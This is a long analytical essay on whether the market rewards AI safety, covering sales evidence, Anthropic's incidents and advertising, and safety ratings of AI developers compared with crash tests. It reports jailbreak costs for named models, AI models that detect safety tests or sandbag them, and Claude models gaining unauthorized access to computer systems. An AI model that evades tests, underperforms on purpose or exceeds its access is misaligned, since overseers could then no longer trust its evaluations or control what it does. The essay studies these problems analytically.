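Legal protection spread quickly too. In September 2023 Microsoft offered to cover business customers' costs if they were sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants. Google made a similar offer in October, OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December. The four offers came within about four months, and the protection benefits whoever signs the contract. By comparison, Meta took 17 months to follow Anthropic in publishing a safety framework.

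Refusals can benefit the buyer or the public. A retailer wants its shopping assistant to refuse to write hate speech, because the retailer's name is on the assistant. A refusal to help someone make a virus mainly protects the public. But some refusals get in customers' way. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security group Talos, Bianco (2026) complains that increasingly restrictive models slow down security teams in the middle of an attack, while the attackers work without restrictions. He wants organizations to take more control of the AI they use for defense.

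Careful release is the safety promise that benefits buyers least. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly, largely because of its skill at cyberattacks. Two months later it released Fable, a version with safeguards. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, sympathizes with cynics who call such warnings marketing, but also finds it plausible that the danger was real and the caution justified. A warning can be both justified and good marketing, because a company that withholds a model for good reasons still advertises the model's power.

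| What the developer sells | Whom it mainly protects | Whether the buyer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer invented facts | The buyer | Partly, by checking answers |
| Resistance to prompt injection | The buyer | Partly, by testing |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | The buyer's reputation, and outsiders | Partly, by testing |
| Data protection and legal cover | The buyer | Through contracts and audits |
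| Predictable refusals | Either, depending on the request | Only for requests the buyer makes |
| Careful release | Mostly outsiders | The delay is visible, but not whether it was necessary |

Catastrophic-risk research also appears in the 2025 sales sheet, presented as a way of protecting the customer. The sheet describes research suggesting that advanced AI systems might learn to hide their abilities or intentions. People who study loss of control worry about what such a system could do to everyone, while the sheet warns that it could withhold critical information from a business or mislead the people operating it. This is a sensible sales pitch, and it suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect businesses to pay for protecting everybody else.

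Dario Amodei seems to credit Anthropic's governance, rather than its customers, for protecting outsiders. He told TIME in 2024 that the company mostly runs its business as normal, but that its legal structure lets it do the right thing when something affects people "outside the market transaction".

### Anthropic's evidence that safety sells

In the same article, co-founder Jack Clark described Anthropic's essential bet as showing "that a safer technology makes more money". *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), a Fortune profile with a section headed "Safety leads to sales", gives the fullest account of the bet paying off. Amodei told Kahn that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that businesses want, because businesses value trust and reliability. Kahn wrote that many customers thought Claude was harder to push past its guardrails, whether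 to get a bioweapon recipe or a company secret.

His best example is Salesforce, which sells business software. Nick Johnston, who runs its technology partnerships, said Salesforce's customers, especially those in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. Most accounts don't show buyers acting on a belief about safety, as this one does. But it comes from Johnston rather than the customers, and TIME reported that Salesforce is an investor in Anthropic. The kind of safety these customers wanted was also security, which protects the customers themselves.

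Kate Jensen, who had led Anthropic's sales until shortly before the article, said customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work, which she judged by whether it does what they asked. That is a good reason to buy a model, but if following instructions counts as safety, "safety sells" means little more than that customers like products that work.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, refers to enterprises attracted by its "safety-focused positioning". A company has to be more careful in a prospectus than in an interview, because investors can sue over misleading statements. But Anthropic's sentence is conditional, and it does not measure how many customers chose Claude for this reason or what they spend.

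Anthropic's prospectus also warns of catastrophic risks to humanity, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), but it is more exact about price. Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 costs 40% less per task than the earlier Opus 5 and that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000.

### Would the same customers have bought Claude anyway?

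Kahn himself says that Claude has been winning business customers largely because it does their work better, especially in coding. The design software company Figma built much of its early AI on OpenAI's models, but chose Claude for a tool that writes working apps because Claude's code was "consistently impressive". Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some spreadsheet and presentation work after finding that it performed better. The drug company Novo Nordisk used a system built around Claude to cut the time needed to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes.

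Anthropic also had help with distribution from Amazon, another investor, which built Claude into the world's largest cloud service. Many companies could then use Claude with data they already stored there. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI largely to its early focus on businesses.

Market share figures can't separate these explanations because they measure how many businesses use Claude, not why they chose it. In 2025 Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, published survey data that gave Anthropic roughly a third of the business market, OpenAI a quarter and Google about a fifth. OpenAI disputed the figures. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from Ramp, a corporate card company that can see what its customers buy, showing Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April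 2026.

Menlo has also asked buyers for their reasons. In its 2024 survey, companies that changed models cited security and safety slightly more often than price or performance, but by mid-2025 Menlo reported that performance drove switching. Menlo has an interest in the answer, and the 2024 survey also combined "security and safety", so a buyer worried about leaked files and a buyer worried about terrorists would have given the same response. Worry about leaks seems much more common. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, report that startups were more concerned about cybersecurity than existential risk, even after a hack involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face had set off a debate about rogue AI.

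A choice experiment would be better than asking buyers for their reasons. Researchers would have buyers choose repeatedly between imaginary models that differ in price, coding ability, hallucination rate and safeguards against misuse, then work out how much extra they would pay for each improvement. If, to invent an example, buyers would pay 10% more to halve the hallucination rate but nothing for better safeguards against bioweapons, that would show demand for visible product safety but not for third-party safety, with performance held fixed. Even this method might overstate how much buyers care about safety, just as American drivers gave safety much more weight when interviewers brought it up than when they had to think of it themselves.

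Businesses have paid more for Claude than for rival models, which Kahn found considerably cheaper in late 2025. He thought they paid extra because Claude was slightly more accurate on essential tasks, and that this could change as the models became more alike. An IBM executive told him that a coding tool IBM had built partly on Claude would probably have been too expensive if it had used only Claude.

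By June 2026 cost had become a bigger complaint. An AI consultant told Axios about a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said some open-source models were just as good. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* still lists trust beside cost among the things that matter to enterprises. A strong safety brand should make customers slower to leave over price, but executives like Rogers evidently don't feel held back by it.

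### Do sales follow hallucination rates?

Hallucination is the fairest test of whether visible product safety sells, because it hurts the buyer and outsiders publish scores for it. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests how often models guess when they don't know a fact. In October and November 2026 it reported these hallucination rates:

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
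| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

A rate of 59% means that a model guessed on 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong. On the rest of those questions, it admitted that it didn't know. Suppose one model has a rate of 59% and answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. It gives about 18 wrong answers and declines 12 questions. A second model, with a rate of 4%, answers 50 correctly, gives two wrong answers and declines 48. (The numbers of correct answers are invented.) The first model makes nine times as many errors, but some buyers would prefer it because it also answers 20 more questions correctly.

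The available sales figures don't follow this rate. If buyers chose mainly by it, Google would be far ahead and Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI. Google was third in Menlo's survey, and Anthropic, rather than Google, overtook OpenAI in Ramp's data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, and gives how impressive Astra was as one reason. A later version of Astra has the worst rate in the table.

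This is suggestive at best, because all of these sales came before the scores. Companies also take months to change suppliers, so any effect of Google's low rates may not have appeared yet. Sales of each model through early 2027 would be a better test, especially if researchers could compare customers who do a lot of factual work, such as law firms, with customers who mainly write code and can often catch a mistake by running the program.

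The scores may also have little to do with the errors businesses see. The test covers facts a model has to remember, whereas a company often supplies the documents the model needs. A model that makes up answers to obscure questions might still summarize a contract accurately.

Daniela Amodei claimed in February 2024 that Claude had the lowest hallucination rate on the market. By this measure, Anthropic could not have made that claim in autumn 2026. Yet its annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion by the time it filed its draft registration, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Most of that revenue is therefore unlikely to have come from Claude being better than its competitors at admitting when it doesn't know something.

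### What happened after safety incidents

Customers who were paying for safety should leave when it fails, so incidents are another way to see whether buyers care. Anthropic had several incidents in the summer of 2026.

In June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that the order was a response to a jailbreak of Fable, which Amazon had apparently reported. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer, so businesses that relied on Fable lost access to it because of a danger to other people's computers.

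If a regulator may turn off a model that endangers outsiders, buyers have a selfish reason to prefer one with strong safeguards. But the order was against Anthropic, which has the best-known safety brand in the industry, over a technique that it said had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find unaided. Some customers may have concluded that they should keep a second supplier, however careful the first one was.

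On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Its revenue grew by a little under half in the third quarter, much more slowly than before. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a weak period in the models' practical quality relative to competitors, customers' dislike of several versions of Opus, and possibly a seasonal dip, rather than to the incidents. Dotan and colleagues mention a Ramp report that AI spending per employee fell slightly in August, so some of the slowdown may have been unrelated to Anthropic.

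Mowshowitz also lists "data retention issues" with Fable. If Anthropic lost sales over those, businesses were reacting to the safety of their own data. There is no comparable sign that they left over the break-ins. A count of customers who left after July 30, with their reasons, would be much better evidence than one quarter's total revenue.

### "There's hope in hard questions"

Safety talk might also put people off. Anthropic took its safety message to a mass audience with a television advertisement, "There's hope in hard questions", which it launched in July 2026 and showed during the World Cup quarterfinal between Argentina and Switzerland. In *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, Landymore (2026) describes how the advertisement opens on a burning house, with recorded voices of real people playing over the images. One voice asks "Can AI be trusted?" while software scans the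 faces in a crowd. Another asks who will hit the brakes if necessary, and the advertisement cuts to a cemetery.

Halfway through the film, the questions become more hopeful, and people wonder whether AI could cure diseases or help them become better teachers and mothers. Anthropic said in *Inviting hard questions* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the film, that it had asked 52,000 Americans and 81,000 Claude users about AI. It also promised to report publicly on what it does about their concerns and to be clear about where it might fall short. Unlike the film, these promises give outsiders something to hold the company to later.

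The film attracted plenty of ridicule. Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, wrote that he thought it was satire. TechRadar's *'I thought it was satire'* (2026) found mixed YouTube comments, from "dystopian marketing slop" to "profoundly beautiful". People who comment online are a poor sample of football viewers, and none of this shows whether anyone stopped using Claude or signed up for it.

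Gioino thinks the advertisement made all AI companies look dangerous, including Anthropic. She cites 2026 polls showing how little goodwill there was to lose:

- Gallup found that nearly half of American adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up sharply from the year before.
- Pew found that most Americans think AI is advancing too fast, and only a small minority expect its effect over the next two decades to be positive on balance.
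- Quinnipiac found that more than three quarters trust AI only rarely or sometimes.

But these polls are about AI in general, so they can't show whether Anthropic's warnings caused the distrust. In an August post that Willison (2026) quotes, Dario Amodei denied that they had. He called the problem a decades-old "crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry, and thought the answer was to cure cancer, not to run a glossy campaign saying that AI will. Jeff Beer, in Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions*, similarly blames layoffs and data centers for much of the hostility. He adds that it is hard for AI companies to advertise well, because cheerful advertisements trivialize the risks and serious ones seem insincere.

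Gioino notes that Americans' use of AI is still rising despite the distrust. Airlines worried that frightened customers would take the train instead. AI developers don't yet seem to be losing customers this way, at least not enough to show in overall use.

### Why businesses and the public may respond differently

An earlier Anthropic campaign did much better. Two Super Bowl commercials made fun of OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT and promised that Claude would stay free of it. MediaPost's *Day 5 Cannes Lions Awards* (2026) reports that they won the top film prize at the Cannes Lions advertising festival in June 2026. Advertising professionals award that prize, not customers, and humor may have helped the commercials win. Still, Claude's users can see whether it shows advertisements and benefit directly if it doesn't, whereas viewers can't check who will slow AI down, and everyone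 would share the benefit.

Businesses are better able to treat safety as something to buy. A large company may have a security team that reviews each supplier, and Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise* page directs these teams to published certifications and data policies. A company can also lose a client or face a lawsuit because of one bad answer, so a supplier that talks about what could go wrong sounds diligent to its buyers. Gioino makes this point, although she suspects business buyers would have trusted Anthropic's motives anyway.

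Consumers choosing a chatbot have no procurement department and may pay nothing. Amodei told Kahn that consumer companies tend to make money from users' attention, which rewards addictive products, and that selling to businesses aligned Anthropic's incentives better with safety. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is plausible for harms to users. It applies much less to harms to other people, because a business has no more reason than a consumer to pay for research on bioweapons risks.

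More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, MediaPost reports, so alarming some consumers probably won't hurt it much. Alarm may not hurt Claude even among the people who dislike AI most. Jarboe (2026), in *AI Brand Preference Now Splits By Generation*, reports that Generation Z's preference for Claude is nearly eight times that of baby boomers, even though young people are gloomy about AI in Gallup's poll. A careful image may appeal to skeptical young people, or they may simply know more AI brands than baby boomers do. Jarboe warns that people willing to consider a brand don't necessarily trust it.

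## How ratings of AI developers compare with crash tests

People can use outside ratings to check whether an AI developer deserves its careful image. Peter Mattson, founder of the industry consortium MLCommons, thinks AI models need standard tests just as cars and planes do, according to KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs*. But the best-known ratings grade different things. The Future of Life Institute grades how companies behave, the French nonprofit SaferAI grades what they promise in writing, and MLCommons grades how the companies' chatbots answer dangerous questions.

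### How companies behave

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. Most of the institute's money came from a cryptocurrency donation in 2021, so it doesn't depend on the companies it grades. Its staff gathered evidence from public documents, published test results and a company survey, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew about, weighing the indicators however they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

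| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Change since winter 2025 | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Same | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | Down | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | Same | D |
| Meta | D+ | Up | F |
| Z.ai | D- | Down | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | Same | F |
| xAI | F | Down | F |
| DeepSeek | F | Down | F |
| Mistral | F | New | F |

Existential safety, the domain closest to catastrophic-risk research, covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic's D+ there has a limited effect on its overall grade because the average also includes a B+ for sharing information and a B for governance. In 2009, Euro NCAP stopped letting carmakers offset a weak category with strong ones. If the institute capped the overall grade at the lowest domain grade, no company would get more than a D+.

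The institute's opinions also affect what it counts. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe, though a careful company might reasonably do neither.

### What companies promise

SaferAI assesses only safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, for a framework that never mentions it, to 100%, for an exemplary description. Some criteria carry more weight than others, but four areas count equally toward the overall score: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance.

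Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and the Emirati company G42 with 24%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, while Cohere came last with 8%. A framework that matched the best company on every criterion would score only 51%. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after this assessment, and SaferAI updated its ratings that July.

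Wording strongly affects AI developers' ratings. A company that says it "may" pause development scores lower than one that says it "will". That is sensible, because nobody can show that a company broke a promise to consider pausing. But penalizing vague wording also changes the ranking. SaferAI put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, whose framework uses vaguer language, while the Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead.

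### How chatbots answer

MLCommons' members include some of the companies whose models it grades. For its AILuminate benchmark, it sends a chatbot thousands of prompts in 12 categories, including weapons of mass destruction, defamation, and unqualified legal advice. Other AI models then judge which replies break the benchmark's rules.

All the grades except the top one are relative to a reference system, which combines the results of two of the safest small open models. If the reference system gave unacceptable replies to 2% of prompts (an invented figure), a chatbot would be graded very good with a rate below 1%, good between 1% and 3%, fair between 3% and 6%, and poor above 6%. The top grade, excellent, has a fixed threshold of 0.1%.

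MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades named systems, all from 2024. It rates Claude 3.5 Sonnet very good, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro good, and Mistral Large fair by itself and good with a filter on its output. MLCommons' later *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives draft results on resistance to jailbreaks but leaves out the systems' names, so buyers can't use it to choose a system the way they use crash ratings to choose a car.

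### The comparison with cars

| Feature | IIHS crash tests | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same test for all | Yes | Same indicators, but each expert weighs them differently | Yes | Yes |
| Tester independent of the maker | Yes, insurers pay | Yes | Mostly, but it helped write one framework | Partly, since some members make the models |
| Product bought off the shelf | Usually | Only for some of the evidence | No, it grades documents | Yes, it tests publicly available systems |
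| Physical outcome measured | Yes, on a dummy and the car | No | No | No, only text |
| Score known to predict real harm | Yes, for deaths | No | No | No |
| Result shown at the point of sale | Yes, in dealers' advertising | No | No | No |

AI developer ratings differ most from crash tests in the evidence that they predict harm. IIHS can check its ratings against death records, but no comparable evidence shows that an AI company with a C+ harms fewer people than one with a D.

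A newer test from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, gets closer to measuring what a product can withstand. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get past a model's safeguards. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI recombined known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons.

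An attack that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 in every domain cost $58 to develop, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These figures are for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools without much skill, so an expert might find a jailbreak more easily.

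Another new rating appears close to the point of sale, on the Artificial Analysis site, which buyers already use to compare models' intelligence and price. The site added a safety index on December 1, 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the score combines five tests and rewards models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. If it rewarded only refusals, a model that refused everything would get the top score.

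Artificial Analysis chose harms that its industry partners were most worried about, including cyberattacks, weapons and child abuse. It left out data privacy for now because the right answer depends heavily on context. So its index mostly covers safety for people other than the user, like Euro NCAP's separate pedestrian scores, which did little by themselves to make carmakers compete.

### Models that recognize or remember the test

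Some AI models can tell when someone is testing them. According to Intelligibberish's *Why AI Safety Testing Can't Be Trusted* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report warned that this was becoming more common and that models were finding loopholes in tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* summarizes a December 2026 report in which OpenAI said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

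Some cars have also behaved differently during tests. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. But Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, and investigators could look for it. An AI model can learn similar behavior in training without anyone at the company intending it.

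Statistics can help detect some sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), written as part of work for the UK AI Security Institute, analyzed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Its method estimates each model's abilities and properties of each question, such as difficulty. The paper showed that this method can detect naive sandbagging, but a model that fails more cleverly might escape notice. Sandbagging mainly distorts tests of dangerous abilities. For tests of refusal, the bigger worry is a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested.

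Test questions can also leak into training data. A carmaker can read IIHS's test procedure before designing a car, but this does fairly little harm because a structure that survives the crash in the laboratory will usually survive a similar one on the road. A model trained on the test questions may have learned only the right replies to them. MLCommons therefore keeps 12,000 of its 24,000 prompts in each language private. The security company Gray Swan keeps all its test questions private, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. But outsiders can't judge whether secret questions are fair.

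AI products also change much faster than cars. A crash rating usually applies for years, until the carmaker redesigns the car. The Future of Life Institute's latest evidence ends on June 3, 2026, months before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan has more current results. It reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4% of single attempts to get help with chemical weapons, compared with 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

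A developer can also change a model without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their method can detect such a change, and that for several benchmarks about ten well-chosen questions can replace the whole test. Repeating tests every week may therefore be practical.

### Grades based on documents

Neither the Future of Life Institute nor SaferAI can see much of what happens inside a company. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume that official reports are truthful. SaferAI gives credit for a commitment whether or not the company keeps it, so its method would have given Volvo credit for Vision 2020 as soon as Volvo announced the target.

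xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish such results. A company can also have better safety practices than its documents show. A score based on documents therefore can't distinguish careful companies that publish little from careless ones with good documents, though outsiders do have less to hold a company to if it makes no public commitments.

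### When a safety score measures intelligence

Even a test run honestly can measure the wrong thing. Developers used to have many tests to choose from. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cited a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measured safety or just general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They used these scores to calculate the single scale that best captured the differences between models. This scale accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared each model's place on the scale with its place on each safety benchmark.

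A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative one that more capable models tended to do worse on safety:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
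| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −67% |

The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so TruthfulQA was about as good a test of ability as they were. The amount of computing power used to train a model predicted its TruthfulQA score equally well. A developer could train a bigger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Benchmarks of moral knowledge were more prone to this than benchmarks of behavior, because a capable model can give the right answer to a moral question and still act badly.

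This may not matter to a buyer, who gets a model that repeats fewer myths whether the improvement came from safety work or from greater intelligence. It matters more for judging what a safety-branded developer's safety budget achieves, because a score that rises with every bigger model would have risen without that budget.

Later researchers have found other problems:

- Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently. The accuracy score from BBQ agreed better with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, although it is often the only bias result that developers publish.
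- *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* shows that models which did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless ones. Some high safety scores may therefore just mean that a model refuses a lot.
- *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) looks at benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. In one of them, models have to spot unsafe behavior in records of what agents did. A program that labeled every record unsafe would have beaten five real models on a common scoring method, because the method gives no credit for recognizing safe behavior.

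IIHS's grades have faults too, but nobody could earn a good one by building a faster engine.

### Has a rating changed anything?

No one seems to have measured how an AI safety rating affects sales, as Duong and Scott did for IIHS awards. Anthropic leads both company ratings and sells well, but it also sells well for other reasons. The launch of the Artificial Analysis index could provide a better test. Researchers could compare how much people used high-scoring and low-scoring models in the weeks before and after December 1, leaving out any model whose price or version changed during those weeks.

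Several testers hope to influence contracts. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) publishes scorecards to help companies decide which models to approve, and FAR.AI suggests that governments require its minimum standard when they buy AI. These suggestions don't show that anyone has won or lost a contract over a rating. The AI Safety Index would be awkward to use this way because it doesn't certify how safely any particular model performs (eWeek, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026).

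Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute had graded before, one received a higher grade, three the same grade and four a lower one. Some of the lower grades may reflect a harder test, because the institute added a panel member and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. xAI stopped answering the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

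The companies might have retreated further if nobody had been grading them. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, the kind of response a rating is supposed to produce. But legal deadlines were also approaching in Europe and the United States, and those may better explain why Meta published the framework.

Carmakers reacted much more strongly to the small overlap test than AI developers have to their ratings. Carmakers had an achievable grade to aim for and could advertise it for the car that earned it. An AI developer can hardly advertise a C+, even if it is the best grade in the industry.

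### Rating a catastrophe that hasn't happened

Crash testers can find out which measurements matter by comparing them with deaths in real crashes. Nobody can check a catastrophic-risk rating this way, so testers would have to break a disaster into steps and measure each one.

The yearly risk that a model contributes to a biological attack is roughly the number of people who seriously try to use it for one each year, multiplied by the chance that a given person gets past the safeguards, multiplied by the chance that the model's help then leads to a successful attack. If 50 people try, and the chances are 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 (all invented figures), the risk is 1 in 2,000 a year. FAR.AI and Gray Swan measure something close to the chance of getting past the safeguards. Testers can partly study the chance that the model's help leads to an attack through controlled trials of how much it helps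 people with difficult laboratory work. The number of people who try is largely guesswork. A tenfold error in any of these estimates causes a tenfold error in the result.

Loss of control is even harder to test for, because testers would need to know what a model can do, what it attempts without being asked, and whether the company's monitoring would catch those attempts. A model that can detect a test could give misleading results on all three.

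A rating also needs a limit to judge the result against. Stelling and colleagues want each company to state the greatest risk it will accept, then pair measurable warning signs with required safeguards. If a model gives novices more than a certain amount of help with weapons, for example, its filters would have to block a certain share of attacks, or the company would pause. Every company scored below 25% on stating its limit.

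Testers could partly check a rating against smaller failures. If companies with better grades had fewer break-ins by their own AI agents, the grades would deserve more trust. But such data could be as unreliable as airlines' incident reports, and a company good at preventing small accidents may still be unprepared for a very large one.

A safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system's risk is acceptable, could supply some of what a grade can't. The developer might argue that the model is unable to cause a disaster, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. Critics can then challenge the weakest step, such as a claim of inability based on a test the model may have failed on purpose. But the developer writes the case, and Boeing's dealings with the FAA over the 737 MAX show the danger of regulators relying on a manufacturer's own account.

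Outside evaluators based at a company could check whether the argument matches what the company does. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators. Such evaluators could examine how well a developer protects its models from theft, which the Future of Life Institute can't grade because companies rarely disclose it. They could also see how staff use new models before release and whether managers overrule a safety team.

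Access alone wouldn't be enough. Kaiyom and colleagues noted in 2024 that outside groups had tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, but that other researchers couldn't corroborate the results. Resident evaluators would need the right to publish unfavorable results and a salary that didn't depend on the company they were evaluating.

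## Which kinds of AI safety research commercial demand has paid for

Even without ratings that buyers trust, a developer loses money when its model embarrasses a client, so it has a reason to study how to prevent such failures. How much of this research it funds depends on whom the failures harm and whether those people can make the developer lose money.

### Why companies normally spend on safety

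*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists three main sources of pressure on companies to make safe products: customers avoid dangerous products or pay less for them, injured people sue, and regulators set minimum standards. The paper, whose three authors were then at OpenAI, argues that each might be too weak for AI.

Customers can only avoid a risk they know about. Neural networks are hard to interpret even for the people who build them, so a developer may believe its system is safe and spend too little on safety. Waiting to see which products cause accidents doesn't help customers when an accident can't be undone.

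People who sue a company can't recover more than it has. If a hypothetical disaster did $10 trillion of damage and the company responsible was worth $1 trillion, the victims would recover at most a tenth of their losses, so the threat of lawsuits would give the company at most a tenth of the financial incentive for prevention that it should have.

Regulating AI requires a detailed understanding of the technology, and developers can move to another country. Very little AI-specific regulation existed in 2019. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It also says that most risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to make some practices legal requirements.

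Competition can weaken these pressures further. If the first company to build a system earns the most, each developer gains by cutting safety work that slows it down. Its rivals then do the same, and they all end up in roughly the same positions with more dangerous products. Drug companies also want to be first, but regulation, lawsuits and market pressure stop them from cutting safety below a certain level.

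This argument assumes that being first is worth a lot, though Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later entrants often do better. They also treat companies as caring only about profit, which they don't believe but assume as a kind of worst case.

### How much safety would a market buy?

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, makes the same assumption about profit and calculates what follows. In this model, one AI provider sells access to several competing businesses. They could be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Events happen in this order:

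1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each client negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The clients compete for customers.

At each step, everyone anticipates what will happen in the later ones. A client's cost of serving one customer, before the fee, is:

a + b/n^β

Here n is the amount of safety training data, the provider's plus the client's. The provider's data counts for less because it is less relevant to the client's work. The constant a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents when n is 1. The higher β is, the faster accidents become rarer as data is added.

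Suppose that a is $1, b is 60 cents and β is 0.5, so that n^β is the square root of n. An agency that handles a million inquiries a year would have these avoidable accident costs:

| Training examples | Accident cost per inquiry | Accident cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 cents | $60,000 |
| 400 | 3 cents | $30,000 |
| 1,600 | 1.5 cents | $15,000 |

If each training example costs $20, going from 100 to 400 examples costs $6,000 and saves $30,000 in a year. Going from 400 to 1,600 costs $24,000 and saves $15,000 in a year. An agency that counts only one year's savings would stop at about 600 examples.

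The agency counts only the accident costs it bears. If each accident also did nine times as much damage to strangers as to the agency, about 2,800 examples would be best overall, but the agency would still stop at 600. A regulator could change this with fines, which raise b.

Tsoy finds that clients generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents can take business from its rivals, so safety is worth paying for even though the industry as a whole gains much less from it.

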